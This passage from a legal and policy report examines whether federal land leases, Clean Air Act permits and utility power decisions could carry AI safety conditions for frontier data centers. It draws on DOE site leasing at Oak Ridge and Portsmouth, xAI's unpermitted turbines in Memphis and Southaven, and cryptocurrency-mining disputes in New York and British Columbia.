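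The First Amendment limits lease terms in a similar way. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could control how American groups spent the money but could not use it to dictate what they said outside the program. The Energy Department could therefore probably require a confidential report on a model trained on its land, but it could not make the developer publicly endorse the administration's views on AI risk.

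The government also has to keep its side of the contract. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million for the right to look for oil off North Carolina. Congress then passed a law that delayed their exploration plans, and the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money. If the Energy Department signed a 20-year lease and decided in the third year that the tenant must test its models, the department could face a similar claim. AI evaluations change quickly, so the original lease would need a term that requires the tenant to follow updated standards and specifies who may update them.

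The government's main remedy as landlord, ending the lease, is drastic. At Oak Ridge, a tenant whose lease ended would have had to clear the site at its own cost or leave buildings to the government without compensation. Developers would take that threat seriously, but the government might hesitate to close a campus worth tens of billions of dollars over a late test report. Lenders would also resist a lease that the government could end over a disputed evaluation. Smaller penalties, such as a fixed payment for each missed evaluation, would be easier to use. Biden's order did call for penalties in separate rules on protecting computing hardware at Defense Department sites.

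### What replaced the order

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House objected to the earlier order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The revocation removed the security and evaluation terms along with the clean power rules.

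The new order focuses on speed. It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW for AI, along with related projects such as power plants and chip factories. The Energy and Interior Departments are to offer suitable sites, and the Defense Department is to lease land competitively when it considers this necessary or desirable. The order neither includes nor forbids terms about models. The departments still use the same leasing statutes as before, so the Energy Secretary could still ask a tenant to accept evaluations.

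If the departments had signed leases before July 2025, the safety terms would not have ended automatically with the order, because a signed lease is a contract. The terms would have bound the tenants, but the government would have been the party entitled to enforce them, and the new administration could have chosen not to.

### Which terms survived at Oak Ridge

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025. In July it chose four of them for development: Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina and Idaho National Laboratory. Its request for proposals at Oak Ridge, issued that September, offered about 245 acres in two areas. One lay beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the other included the footprint of K-25, a uranium enrichment plant from the Manhattan Project.

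The request's requirements and selection criteria kept several of Biden's ideas but dropped those that dealt most directly with AI models:

| Subject | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the site | A plan for frontier training | An account of who will use the computing and for how long |
| Security | Standards that expressly cover model weights | A plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, with no mention of weights |
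| Model evaluation | A memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| National security | Recurring assessments of the tenant's models | Recurring reviews of foreign influence and site security |
| Investors | Disclosure, with a power to limit some investors' roles | Disclosure, majority US ownership and a ban on listed entities |
| Government use | Access to models, where appropriate | Optional offers of computing and research cooperation |
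| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | New generation of any kind, or a plan to partner on it |

Foreign-ownership screening became much more detailed. A company had to be organized in the United States and have majority domestic ownership and control. It had to disclose foreign connections and report changes within 15 business days. The department might also require advance notice of new directors, of certain technology sales to countries of concern, and of equipment from those countries that would connect to the internet. If the department found a serious risk that the tenant could not reduce, it could end the lease, and the tenant could not appeal the review decision.

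This shows that the department was willing to supervise a tenant closely for the whole life of a lease, and to make the lease depend on matters other than rent and construction. The department chose to apply this arrangement to foreign influence, but it could use the same one for AI evaluations, with disclosure at the start, updates when circumstances change, and termination if a serious risk remains.

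The security plan could also protect model weights in practice, since a thief might reach them through a network or faulty equipment. The department expected to refine each plan with the tenant, based on existing standards. But the project plan, of which security was one of 17 parts, was among the least important factors in choosing a winner. The most important were the return to the government and the company's finances.

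One general clause in the request prohibited any use of the property that adversely affected "the adequate protection of the health and safety" of workers, the community or the government. A lawyer could argue that training a model capable of helping a terrorist violates this clause. But a court would more likely apply it to chemical leaks than to a model's abilities, because the department listed such uses among those that would interfere with the security and operation of the site.

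The department attached a draft lease for the area beside the laboratory and reserved the right to add requirements needed to comply with law or its own policies. Negotiators could therefore have put evaluations back in, but applicants had no notice that they would need to offer any.

### Environmental review of federal leases

A data center on private land may need no federal environmental study. A federal lease usually triggers one under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before deciding on them. The amount of work depends on the likely effects:

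- An agency can apply a categorical exclusion if the action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect.
- If the effects are uncertain, the agency prepares an environmental assessment. Congress set a limit of 75 pages and one year in 2023.
- If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement, normally within 150 pages and two years.

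At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department had to finish its environmental review before signing a lease or make the lease conditional on the result. During the review, a developer could typically design the campus and apply for permits but not break ground. The developer could prepare the environmental study itself or pay a contractor that the department selected. The K-25 land had an advantage because a 2011 assessment had already found no significant impact from a range of industrial uses there.

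Trump's order was meant to reduce this work further. It gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data center projects and directed the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new ones. Agencies would also presume that federal financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost did not trigger NEPA. New exclusions might suit a data center on old industrial land that takes power from the grid, but a 1 GW campus with its own gas plant would be harder to fit into a class of projects that normally has no significant environmental effect.

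The Supreme Court also narrowed what an agency has to study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate because the Board had not fully examined the extra drilling in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. All eight participating justices voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that courts should defer substantially to agencies on the scope of a study, and that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.

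Justice Sotomayor and two others reached the same result for a narrower reason. The Board had no power to reject the railroad over harm from the oil it would carry, so studying that harm could not have changed the Board's decision. This reasoning would not protect the Energy Department in the same way, because the department, as a landlord choosing a tenant, may be able to consider what the tenant's models could do. An opponent of a data center lease might therefore argue that the department had to study the dangers of AI.

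That argument would probably fail on other grounds. Misuse of a model would usually happen long after training, in another place and through another person's choices, like the refining on the Gulf Coast. NEPA also concerns the physical environment. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), residents near Three Mile Island wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of living with the risk of another nuclear accident. The Supreme Court held that NEPA did not require this, because the risk of an accident is not itself an effect on the physical environment.

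Even if the department seriously considered AI risk in a NEPA study, the study would not authorize it to impose a safety condition. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Court held that NEPA requires agencies to follow a process and does not dictate the outcome. If a study found that a tenant's models might help someone build a weapon, the department could still sign the lease. To require the tenant to run evaluations, the department would have to write them into the lease using its powers as landlord.

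### What happened to the sites in 2026

The Oak Ridge request led to no data center lease. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Energy Department was not accepting the proposals it had solicited and had shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky.

In July, NNSA selected the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site power, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear energy. NNSA (2026) stressed that the selection only allowed negotiations. Any agreement would still depend on permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals.

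That same month, the Department of Energy selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah. The energy company NextEra is to build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage at or near the site. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected end of construction. It announces the companies' selection but does not mention a signed lease.

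The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The department announced the project, which SB Energy is developing, in March 2026 (*Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus*, 2026). In August OpenAI said it would lease most of the campus (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The campus is planned for 10 GW (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*), which would make it several times larger than any now operating. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) describes a six-year construction project that also involves Nvidia.

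OpenAI's lease at Portsmouth is with SB Energy rather than the federal government. It will run for 20 years, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*. Biden's order dealt poorly with this arrangement, because the company training the models need not have a contract with the government. If the department's agreement with SB Energy requires the department's consent to subleases, as the Oak Ridge request did, the department could have asked OpenAI for safety commitments before consenting. Otherwise it would have to rely on SB Energy to pass terms on to a tenant that SB Energy badly wants to keep.

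Portsmouth also shows how much a landlord's terms can vary from site to site. SB Energy is Japanese-owned, so it would probably have failed Oak Ridge's requirement of majority domestic ownership. Utility customers in the same position could complain if a regulator treated them so differently, but a rejected Oak Ridge applicant would have little basis for demanding the Portsmouth terms.

In October 2025 the Air Force also invited data center developers to propose projects on five bases, including Edwards in California. Defense Department leases would be a natural place for security terms, since the department already controls who enters its bases, and Trump's order makes leasing there subject to "security and force protection considerations". That phrase covers the safety of the base but does not require evaluations of the tenant's models.

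### Would developers accept safety terms in exchange for land?

No company signed a lease containing Biden's terms, so it is unknown whether developers would accept them to get a federal site. Developers can usually find private land, so their willingness would depend on what the federal site offers. Paducah already has transmission lines, water and fiber. At the Oak Ridge site beside the laboratory, local zoning would not have applied, so the county or city board could not have refused the campus. Developers on federal land can still need approval from other bodies. The Kentucky Public Service Commission, for example, still has to approve the power agreement for Paducah.

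Getting power even slightly sooner could be worth more to a developer than an evaluation costs. If computing equipment costs $30 million per megawatt and lasts five years, a finished 1 GW campus loses about $16 million in equipment value each day it waits for power. A developer could spend several million dollars a year on government evaluations and still save money if using a federal site got it running one day sooner. It would worry more about a term that could stop a training run or end the lease, because it could then lose its whole investment.

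Local officials at Portsmouth are already negotiating what the developer will give in return for tax exemptions. In November, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms under which SB Energy and its affiliates would pay $1.5 billion to local schools, governments and services if they built all 17 planned data center buildings. Each building would be exempt from real property tax for 15 years. The county asked for public comments before reaching a final agreement.

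Federal officials have shown less interest in asking for concessions about AI itself. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the Paducah project would help "ensure the United States wins the AI race". In October, Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh promoted the Ohio project and its $33 billion energy investment (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). The Energy Department could still require evaluations in any lease it has not yet signed, including the one it began negotiating at Savannah River. It would not need a new law to do so, but its leaders would have to be willing to risk slowing a project they are trying to speed up.

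## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: air permits for a frontier training site

A developer that builds on private land and burns gas for power normally needs an air permit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains its Grok models at two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). It ran gas turbines for both without permits. The permits it later obtained required cleaner turbines but do not appear to have delayed any model.

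### Power from Memphis and the Tennessee Valley Authority

xAI set up Colossus 1 in 2024 in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis. The chips arrived long before enough grid power did. The building's existing connection could supply only about 8 MW, and the city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, raised that to 50 MW. xAI wanted 150 MW.

The utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that supplies most of Tennessee and parts of six other states. TVA policy requires board approval for any new load above 100 MW, and the board approved xAI's 150 MW in November 2024. When a new substation opened in May 2025, xAI said it would remove about half the turbines it had been using at the site.

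xAI may have needed the grid more than it expected. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, summarizes a CNBC film in which the company's original plan was to run Colossus without the grid. The data center's load kept damaging the turbines, so xAI turned to TVA and kept gas units and batteries as backup.

TVA has more freedom over its terms than most power suppliers. Its board sets its rates, and neither FERC nor a state utility commission regulates them. The TVA Act also lets the board include terms in its power contracts that it judges "necessary or desirable" for carrying out the Act's purposes, which include industrial development and national defense. If the military uses a model, TVA's lawyers could argue that protecting the model's weights from theft serves national defense.

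That argument is better than any a state utility commission could make, but still weak. Congress mentioned defense in 1933 because TVA was taking over government dams and a nitrate plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. A court following the reasoning of *NAACP v. FPC* would read the word in that context. TVA also has no staff who evaluate AI models. The President appoints the board and can remove its members, so TVA would be unlikely to impose an AI safety condition that the White House opposed.

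### How a Clean Air Act construction permit works

The EPA sets national limits on pollutants such as ozone, fine particles and nitrogen dioxide. Each state writes a plan for meeting the limits, and once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes how a developer gets a construction permit under Mississippi's plan:

1. The developer estimates how much the plant could emit in a year. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant is a major source. Smaller plants still need a state permit unless the plan exempts them.
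2. A major source must use the best available control technology. The permitting agency decides how far this particular plant can cut its pollution, taking account of energy use, environmental effects and cost.
3. The developer uses computer models of the air to show that the plant will not push pollution above the national limits.
4. The public can read the application and comment on it.
5. The developer builds the plant, certifies that it has done so, and must then stay within the permit's emission limits for as long as the plant runs.

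Selective catalytic reduction is usually the best control for a gas turbine's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The system mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Operators often design these systems to remove more than 90% of the nitrogen oxides.

The state, the EPA and private citizens can all enforce these rules. Citizens must usually give 60 days' notice before they sue, and some of their claims cannot go ahead if a government agency is already suing over the violation. But they can sue immediately over a major source built without a construction permit. A judge can order the plant to stop and impose a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury.

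None of these steps involves the computers that use the power. xAI would probably need to revise its permit if it switched to a different type of turbine, but not if it switched the whole campus from answering users' questions to training a model that could design pathogens, because the turbines would emit about the same pollution.

### The Shelby County permit

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, counted as many as 35 turbines at Colossus 1. The Shelby County Health Department handles air permits in Memphis. According to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous online collection of documents on the dispute, the department accepted that large turbines could be exempt as "nonroad engines", a category meant for portable equipment.

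In July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction, limits nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year, and runs until January 2, 2027.

The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit on behalf of the NAACP and a local environmental group. In December 2025 the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted six to one that the appeal was moot, which left the permit in place.

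### Turbines across the state line

By then xAI was building a larger power plant for Colossus 2. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center but under a different state's air regulator. On July 25 an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans for turbines there. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. The department called them "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer and "temporary" because each would stay for less than 12 months.

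xAI applied in August for a permit to build a different, permanent set of turbines. Meanwhile it kept adding temporary ones.

| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | What officials and courts had done |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | First 3 | The state had said they needed no permit |
| December 2025 | 27 | The state was reviewing the application for permanent turbines |
| April 2026 | 33 | The state had approved 41 permanent turbines |
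| May 2026 | 46 | The NAACP had asked a federal court to shut the temporary ones down |
| July 2026 | 59 | The Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss the case |

The first three counts come from the NAACP's filings, the fourth from News From The States and the last from Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). In May the department told reporters that xAI did not have to notify it when adding temporary turbines. When they asked whether the number was limited, the department said it was "evaluating the situation".

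Mississippi issued the permit for the 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. They will have a capacity of 1.2 GW, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Residents could object during public comment but could not veto the permit. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that hundreds of people attended a February hearing to oppose the plant, and that nobody from the community supported it at the March hearing.

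In July the department and the company, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, signed an order setting dates for removing the temporary turbines, whose number had grown to 69. All of them must be removed by July 2027, and the company has turned off 11 so far, according to the Clarke County Tribune. Some can therefore stay past the 12-month limit in the original exemption.

### Are the turbines really mobile?

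Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile sources" but does not define them. Under federal rules, the term covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. A portable generator at a construction site can count as a nonroad engine if it stays in one place for no more than 12 months. xAI's turbines sat on trailers and were supposed to leave within a year, so there was at least an arguable case for exempting them.

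The NAACP mainly answers that Congress excluded from the nonroad category any engine that must meet the EPA's standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to gas turbines above a certain size, even on trailers, and every turbine in Southaven exceeds it. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) adds that one common model at the site is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. xAI had set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines.

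The plan has no general exemption for temporary plants either. It lets the state issue a permit covering several locations to a plant that moves, which would be unnecessary if such plants needed no permit. The NAACP's lawyers wrote that relying on a developer's stated intention to leave would replace the permit program with "a pinky swear". The NAACP also warned that a company could keep replacing its turbines and never need a permit.

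### The EPA's changes in 2026

On January 15, 2026, the EPA published new emission standards for gas turbines. It said in the accompanying explanation that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, not nonroad engines. This undercut the exemptions xAI had relied on in both states. As a concession to companies that need power quickly, the EPA set a looser nitrogen oxide standard for turbines that stay at a site for up to 24 months, but that standard does not exempt their owners from getting a construction permit.

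*Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) includes thermal images of unpermitted xAI turbines still running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the rule.

The EPA has also been loosening the rules on what a developer may build before it gets a permit. Federal rules prohibit a developer from starting "actual construction" of a major source without one. The EPA had long applied this ban to most permanent work on a site. In September 2025, responding to questions about a semiconductor factory in Arizona, it said developers could start building parts of a project that do not emit pollution. It planned to propose a rule in 2026 to write this into its regulations.

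Under this approach, a developer could put up its data center buildings while the state was still reviewing the power plant. This would both strengthen and weaken the permit as leverage over AI. The developer would have more to lose from a refusal, but officials would be under more pressure to approve a power plant for a finished building. xAI would have gained little, because its dispute is about the turbines, which produce the pollution.

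### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference, represented by SELC and Earthjustice, sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026. They want the court to impose penalties and to shut down the unpermitted turbines until xAI has permits and the best available controls. In May they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued.

The Justice Department sided with xAI in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed in June. It noted that the Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit, and argued that this right must include the right to end the suit because the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law. It also warned that the NAACP was trying to shut off power for AI that supports military operations. The department later said that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin backed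 the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, 2026), although his agency had explained in January why turbines like these are stationary sources.

xAI used the military argument too. In October it told a federal appeals court that American forces were relying on Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

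Judge Debra Brown ruled later that month that the government could join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government responded on October 23 by asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection.

On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that citizen suits are constitutional, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. xAI had argued that it relied on the state's letter. Brown accepted that the state had "fairly notified" the company of its position but said that position did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

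The October 30 ruling removed xAI's main defense but did not decide whether the company broke the law. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* lists no developments after the two October rulings, neither of which ordered the turbines shut off or imposed a penalty. If xAI loses, its reliance on the letter could still reduce the penalty, since judges consider a company's good faith.

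Southaven residents have brought a separate case about noise. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports their claim that the power plant has lowered their home values and quality of life. The companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the residents' claims.

### What did the permits change?

The permits most clearly affected the equipment. The NAACP's engineer estimated that the first 27 turbines in Southaven, which had 495 MW of capacity and no permit, could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 3.5 tons per megawatt. The 41 permanent turbines, which are permitted, will have more than twice the capacity but should emit about 425 tons a year, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt. The Memphis permit works out to almost the same rate.

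The permits had much less effect on timing. xAI applied for the Southaven permit on August 22, 2025, and received it 201 days later. If it had waited for the permit and then installed the turbines, Colossus 2 would have gone without their power for most of a year, but xAI had 18 turbines supplying the data center by November.

A company might take that risk because leaving equipment idle could cost more than the maximum penalty. Suppose the first 27 turbines could power about 400 MW of computing after cooling and other overheads. At the earlier figure of $30 million per megawatt over five years, leaving that equipment idle wastes about $6.6 million a day, or $1.3 billion over 201 days. The maximum penalty for one violation a day over the same period is about $25 million. Even if a judge counted each turbine as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, roughly half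 the cost of waiting.

The NAACP has asked a court to order the turbines shut down, which would threaten the company far more than a fine would. More than six months after the request, the court had not granted it, and the company was already replacing the turbines.

The permit rules may also have influenced xAI's choice of Southaven. xAI bought the land there in the same month it received its contested permit in Memphis, and Mississippi's regulator took four days to exempt its turbines. But the property, a former power plant, would have been attractive anyway, and xAI has not said it moved to avoid Shelby County.

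There is no sign that any of this affected model training. By November 2026, Colossus 2 was the second-largest site in Epoch AI's ranking. Neither permit required xAI to report or delay a training run.

### Could an air permit include an AI safety condition?

Air regulators clearly have authority over the turbines, and they can constrain a data center indirectly by limiting how much fuel its power plant burns. New York has refused an air permit to a cryptocurrency mine's power plant, but it did so because of the plant's greenhouse gas emissions. Congress gave air regulators no authority over what a customer does with the electricity.

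An advocate of AI safety conditions could point to broad language in the Clean Air Act. One of the permit program's purposes is to ensure that officials allow more air pollution only after a "careful evaluation of all the consequences". The Act also lets the public comment on alternatives to a plant and on "other appropriate considerations". A resident could therefore submit a comment about the dangers of the model that the turbines would help train.

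The regulator would probably have to consider such a comment, but that would not entitle it to demand an evaluation of the model. "Consequences" in the Act most naturally means the consequences of allowing more pollution. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not depend on whether its power came from a gas turbine or a solar farm, so a permit condition requiring an evaluation would have no connection to clean air.

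Mississippi's regulators lack the expertise to judge AI risk, and they struggled with a question in their own field, which was whether a 200,000-pound turbine on a concrete pad is a mobile source. The department concluded that it was, but a federal judge disagreed.

Enforcement is the strongest part of air permitting. Emission limits apply for as long as a plant runs, inspectors can measure stack emissions, and aerial photographs can show how many turbines are on a site. Citizens can also sue when both the state and the federal government decline to act, as happened in Southaven. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that nearly every major federal environmental law has a similar provision for citizen suits, so the government's attempt to end the case could affect such suits well beyond xAI.

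Congress could copy this arrangement in an AI safety law, but citizens would find it harder to use. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. Two of the NAACP's members live less than a mile from the turbines and breathe the exhaust. Someone who worried that xAI had not tested its next model would have trouble showing a comparable injury.

The NAACP could seek an AI safety commitment in a settlement, but it has no obvious reason to, because its members want cleaner air and less noise. A judge could not simply redirect the penalties to model evaluations. The Clean Air Act lets courts redirect only up to $100,000, and only to projects that are consistent with the Act and benefit public health or the environment.

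xAI has also shown how a developer can avoid an unwelcome condition. It used turbines while it waited for TVA's power in Memphis, and it put the turbines for a Tennessee data center in Mississippi. If Mississippi had demanded a model evaluation in return for the 2026 permit, xAI could have challenged the demand in court and kept running the turbines that the state had already exempted.

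## Cryptocurrency mining in New York and British Columbia: approvals that depended on what the computers did

New York and British Columbia have both made permits or power depend on the type of computing, which regulators in Tennessee and Mississippi did not do for xAI, although the target in both places was cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin and some similar currencies use a method called proof of work, in which computers race to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner records the next batch of transactions and receives new coins. A miner with more computers wins more often, so miners look for cheap electricity and run their machines almost constantly.

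### New York refuses to renew a power plant's permit

The Greenidge power plant, near Seneca Lake in upstate New York, burned coal until it closed in 2011. New owners converted it to natural gas and restarted it in 2017 with a capacity of 107 MW. At first it sold its power to the grid. In 2019 the company added cryptocurrency mining behind the meter, according to Dinolfo (2024), in *Greenidge Generation LLC v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation*.

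Greenidge's air permit allowed the plant to emit the equivalent of about 582,500 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The company applied in 2021 to renew it with the same limit. But New York had passed a climate law in 2019 that required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. The law also told every state agency to consider those limits when issuing permits. Staff at the Department of Environmental Conservation read this as three questions:

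1. Would the permit be inconsistent with the state's emission limits, or interfere with meeting them?
2. If so, is there a justification for granting it anyway?
3. If there is, what alternatives or cuts in emissions should the department require?

The staff refused the renewal in June 2022. They found that the plant's emissions had risen since 2016 and blamed the shift to mining. They also wrote that Greenidge had not shown that the grid needed the plant, or that mining "could provide any economic or social utility for the State". The power regulators that dealt with AI campuses never asked a developer to show that the computing itself was useful.

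Greenidge asked for a hearing, and in 2023 an administrative judge agreed that the department could refuse the permit but wanted to hear evidence on whether there was a justification for granting it. The judge noted that the staff had never asked Greenidge for a justification during the application, and that the company might not have known what to provide. A department official overruled the judge in May 2024 and made the refusal final. According to that decision, the department had to look for a justification only if it was inclined to grant the permit.

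Dinolfo, a state trial judge, annulled the decision that November. He agreed that the climate law let the department refuse permits, as another trial judge had held in 2022 in a case about the Danskammer gas plant. He also accepted the department's finding on emissions, although he thought a reasonable agency could have found the opposite, since Greenidge said its emissions were already 70% below their 1990 level. But he held that the department could not skip the question of justification. He found no rule or policy explaining how the department had decided what it was inclined to do.

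Greenidge had also accused the department of making policy by deciding that mining was not a worthy use of electricity. Dinolfo rejected this claim because the record did not show how the department had reached its decision. The ruling left open how far a permitting agency may judge the social value of computing. If agencies may make such judgments, an opponent of an AI campus with a gas plant could argue that training a dangerous model does not justify the emissions. The argument would not work against a campus that runs on clean power, because the department requires a justification only when emissions conflict with the state's limits.

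The department began a new review, and in January 2025 Dinolfo declined to halt it (*Court denies Greenidge's request to halt DEC permit review*, 2025). The two sides settled in November, before the review produced a decision. Greenidge will get a new permit that cuts its permitted emissions by 44% by 2030. The company says that limit is 25% below its actual emissions. It can keep mining at the plant, which can run more than 20,000 computers (*Cryptominers in Finger Lakes region will get a new air permit*, WRVO, 2025). An appeals court dismissed the remaining appeal in February 2026 at the parties' request (*Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*, Climate Litigation Database).

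The state gained little from more than three years of litigation. In March 2022 Greenidge had offered to cut its permitted emissions by 40% by the end of 2025 and to stop emitting carbon by 2035. The settlement requires a slightly deeper cut, but five years later than Greenidge had offered. In *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal*, Earthjustice objects that the plant can now run for at least five more years in violation of the climate law.

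The refusal also never closed the plant. Under New York law, an expiring permit stays in force until the agency makes a final decision on renewal. After that decision, a temporary court order and then agreements between the parties kept the plant open.

### The two-year pause on new mining plants

Several dozen closed power plants in New York could have followed Greenidge's example. In 2022 the state legislature passed a law to prevent this for two years, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that November. According to the New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal*, the department could not issue a new air permit to a power plant if:

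- the plant burned a carbon-based fuel;
- it supplied at least some behind-the-meter power to a cryptocurrency mine; and
- the mine used proof of work.

Under *N.Y. Envtl. Conserv. Law § 19-0331* (2022), the department could still renew an existing plant's permit unless the renewal would let the mine use more electricity. The law therefore did not stop Greenidge and Digihost's mining plant in North Tonawanda from continuing to operate. It also did not apply to miners who bought power from the grid. Hochul said miners could also use hydro, wind or solar power, BTPM (2022) reported.

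Cryptocurrency advocates complained that the law singled out their industry and ignored other uses of fossil fuels, according to AP's *NY gov signs novel law that limits cryptomining, for now*. A legislature can answer that complaint more easily than a utility can, because US courts usually accept the economic distinctions a legislature makes if they have some rational basis.

The pause ended on November 22, 2024, under the law's two-year limit. The industry had predicted that miners would move to other states, as Blockworks' *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations* reported. It is hard to tell whether the law drove any away, because the mining market was so poor in late 2022 that few companies would have revived an old power plant anyway. Greenidge did place some of its machines with the Canadian forestry firm Conifex, according to The Energy Mag's *British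 Columbia Court Upholds Bitcoin Mining Power Limits* (2025). Conifex had its own dispute over power for mining.

### British Columbia lets its utility turn miners away

BC Hydro, which the province owns, provides about 95% of the electric service in British Columbia and serves about 2 million homes. In 2021 it expected to have surplus energy until about 2031, but then it received an unprecedented number of requests for service from cryptocurrency miners. Serving all of them would have taken about 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for 1.5 million homes, according to evidence described in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (Riley, 2025).

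On December 21, 2022, the provincial cabinet directed the British Columbia Utilities Commission to suspend BC Hydro's duty to serve new cryptocurrency mining projects for 18 months. The commission had ten days to comply and did not hold a hearing. The suspension affected 21 projects, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

Conifex had applied for 150 MW at each of two sites. Running at 95% of capacity, the sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year (300 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.95). That is more than twice what BC Hydro's largest customer site used and almost half the expected output of Site C, a new dam that cost about $16 billion.

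Conifex went to court, arguing that a utility may not discriminate between customers because of what they do with its product. Some old Canadian cases supported this argument. In 1907 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the city of Hamilton could not charge distilleries more for water than other customers. In 1951 an Ontario court stopped the city of Cornwall from cutting off water to a rendering plant, which processes animal remains, over public complaints about the smell. The law let the city cut off customers only for not paying their water bills.

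In the Cornwall case, the city wanted to use an essential service, water, to stop a harm that had nothing to do with supplying it. A utility that refused power to an AI developer because its models were dangerous would be doing much the same.

Conifex lost at trial in February 2024 and on appeal in March 2025. Riley, writing for all three appeal judges, found the older cases different because none involved an economic reason for treating customers differently. British Columbia's commission had approved a special rate for ships that plug in at the dock because of their distinctive needs. It had refused a lower rate for poor households because the rate would have depended on who the customers were rather than how they used electricity. The cabinet could reasonably put miners in the same category as the ships, since miners used huge amounts of power almost continuously.

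Conifex replied that it would pay all the costs of connecting its sites, so other customers would lose nothing. Riley answered that this assumed an unlimited supply of electricity. If BC Hydro had to build or buy more supply for the miners, everyone's rates could rise.

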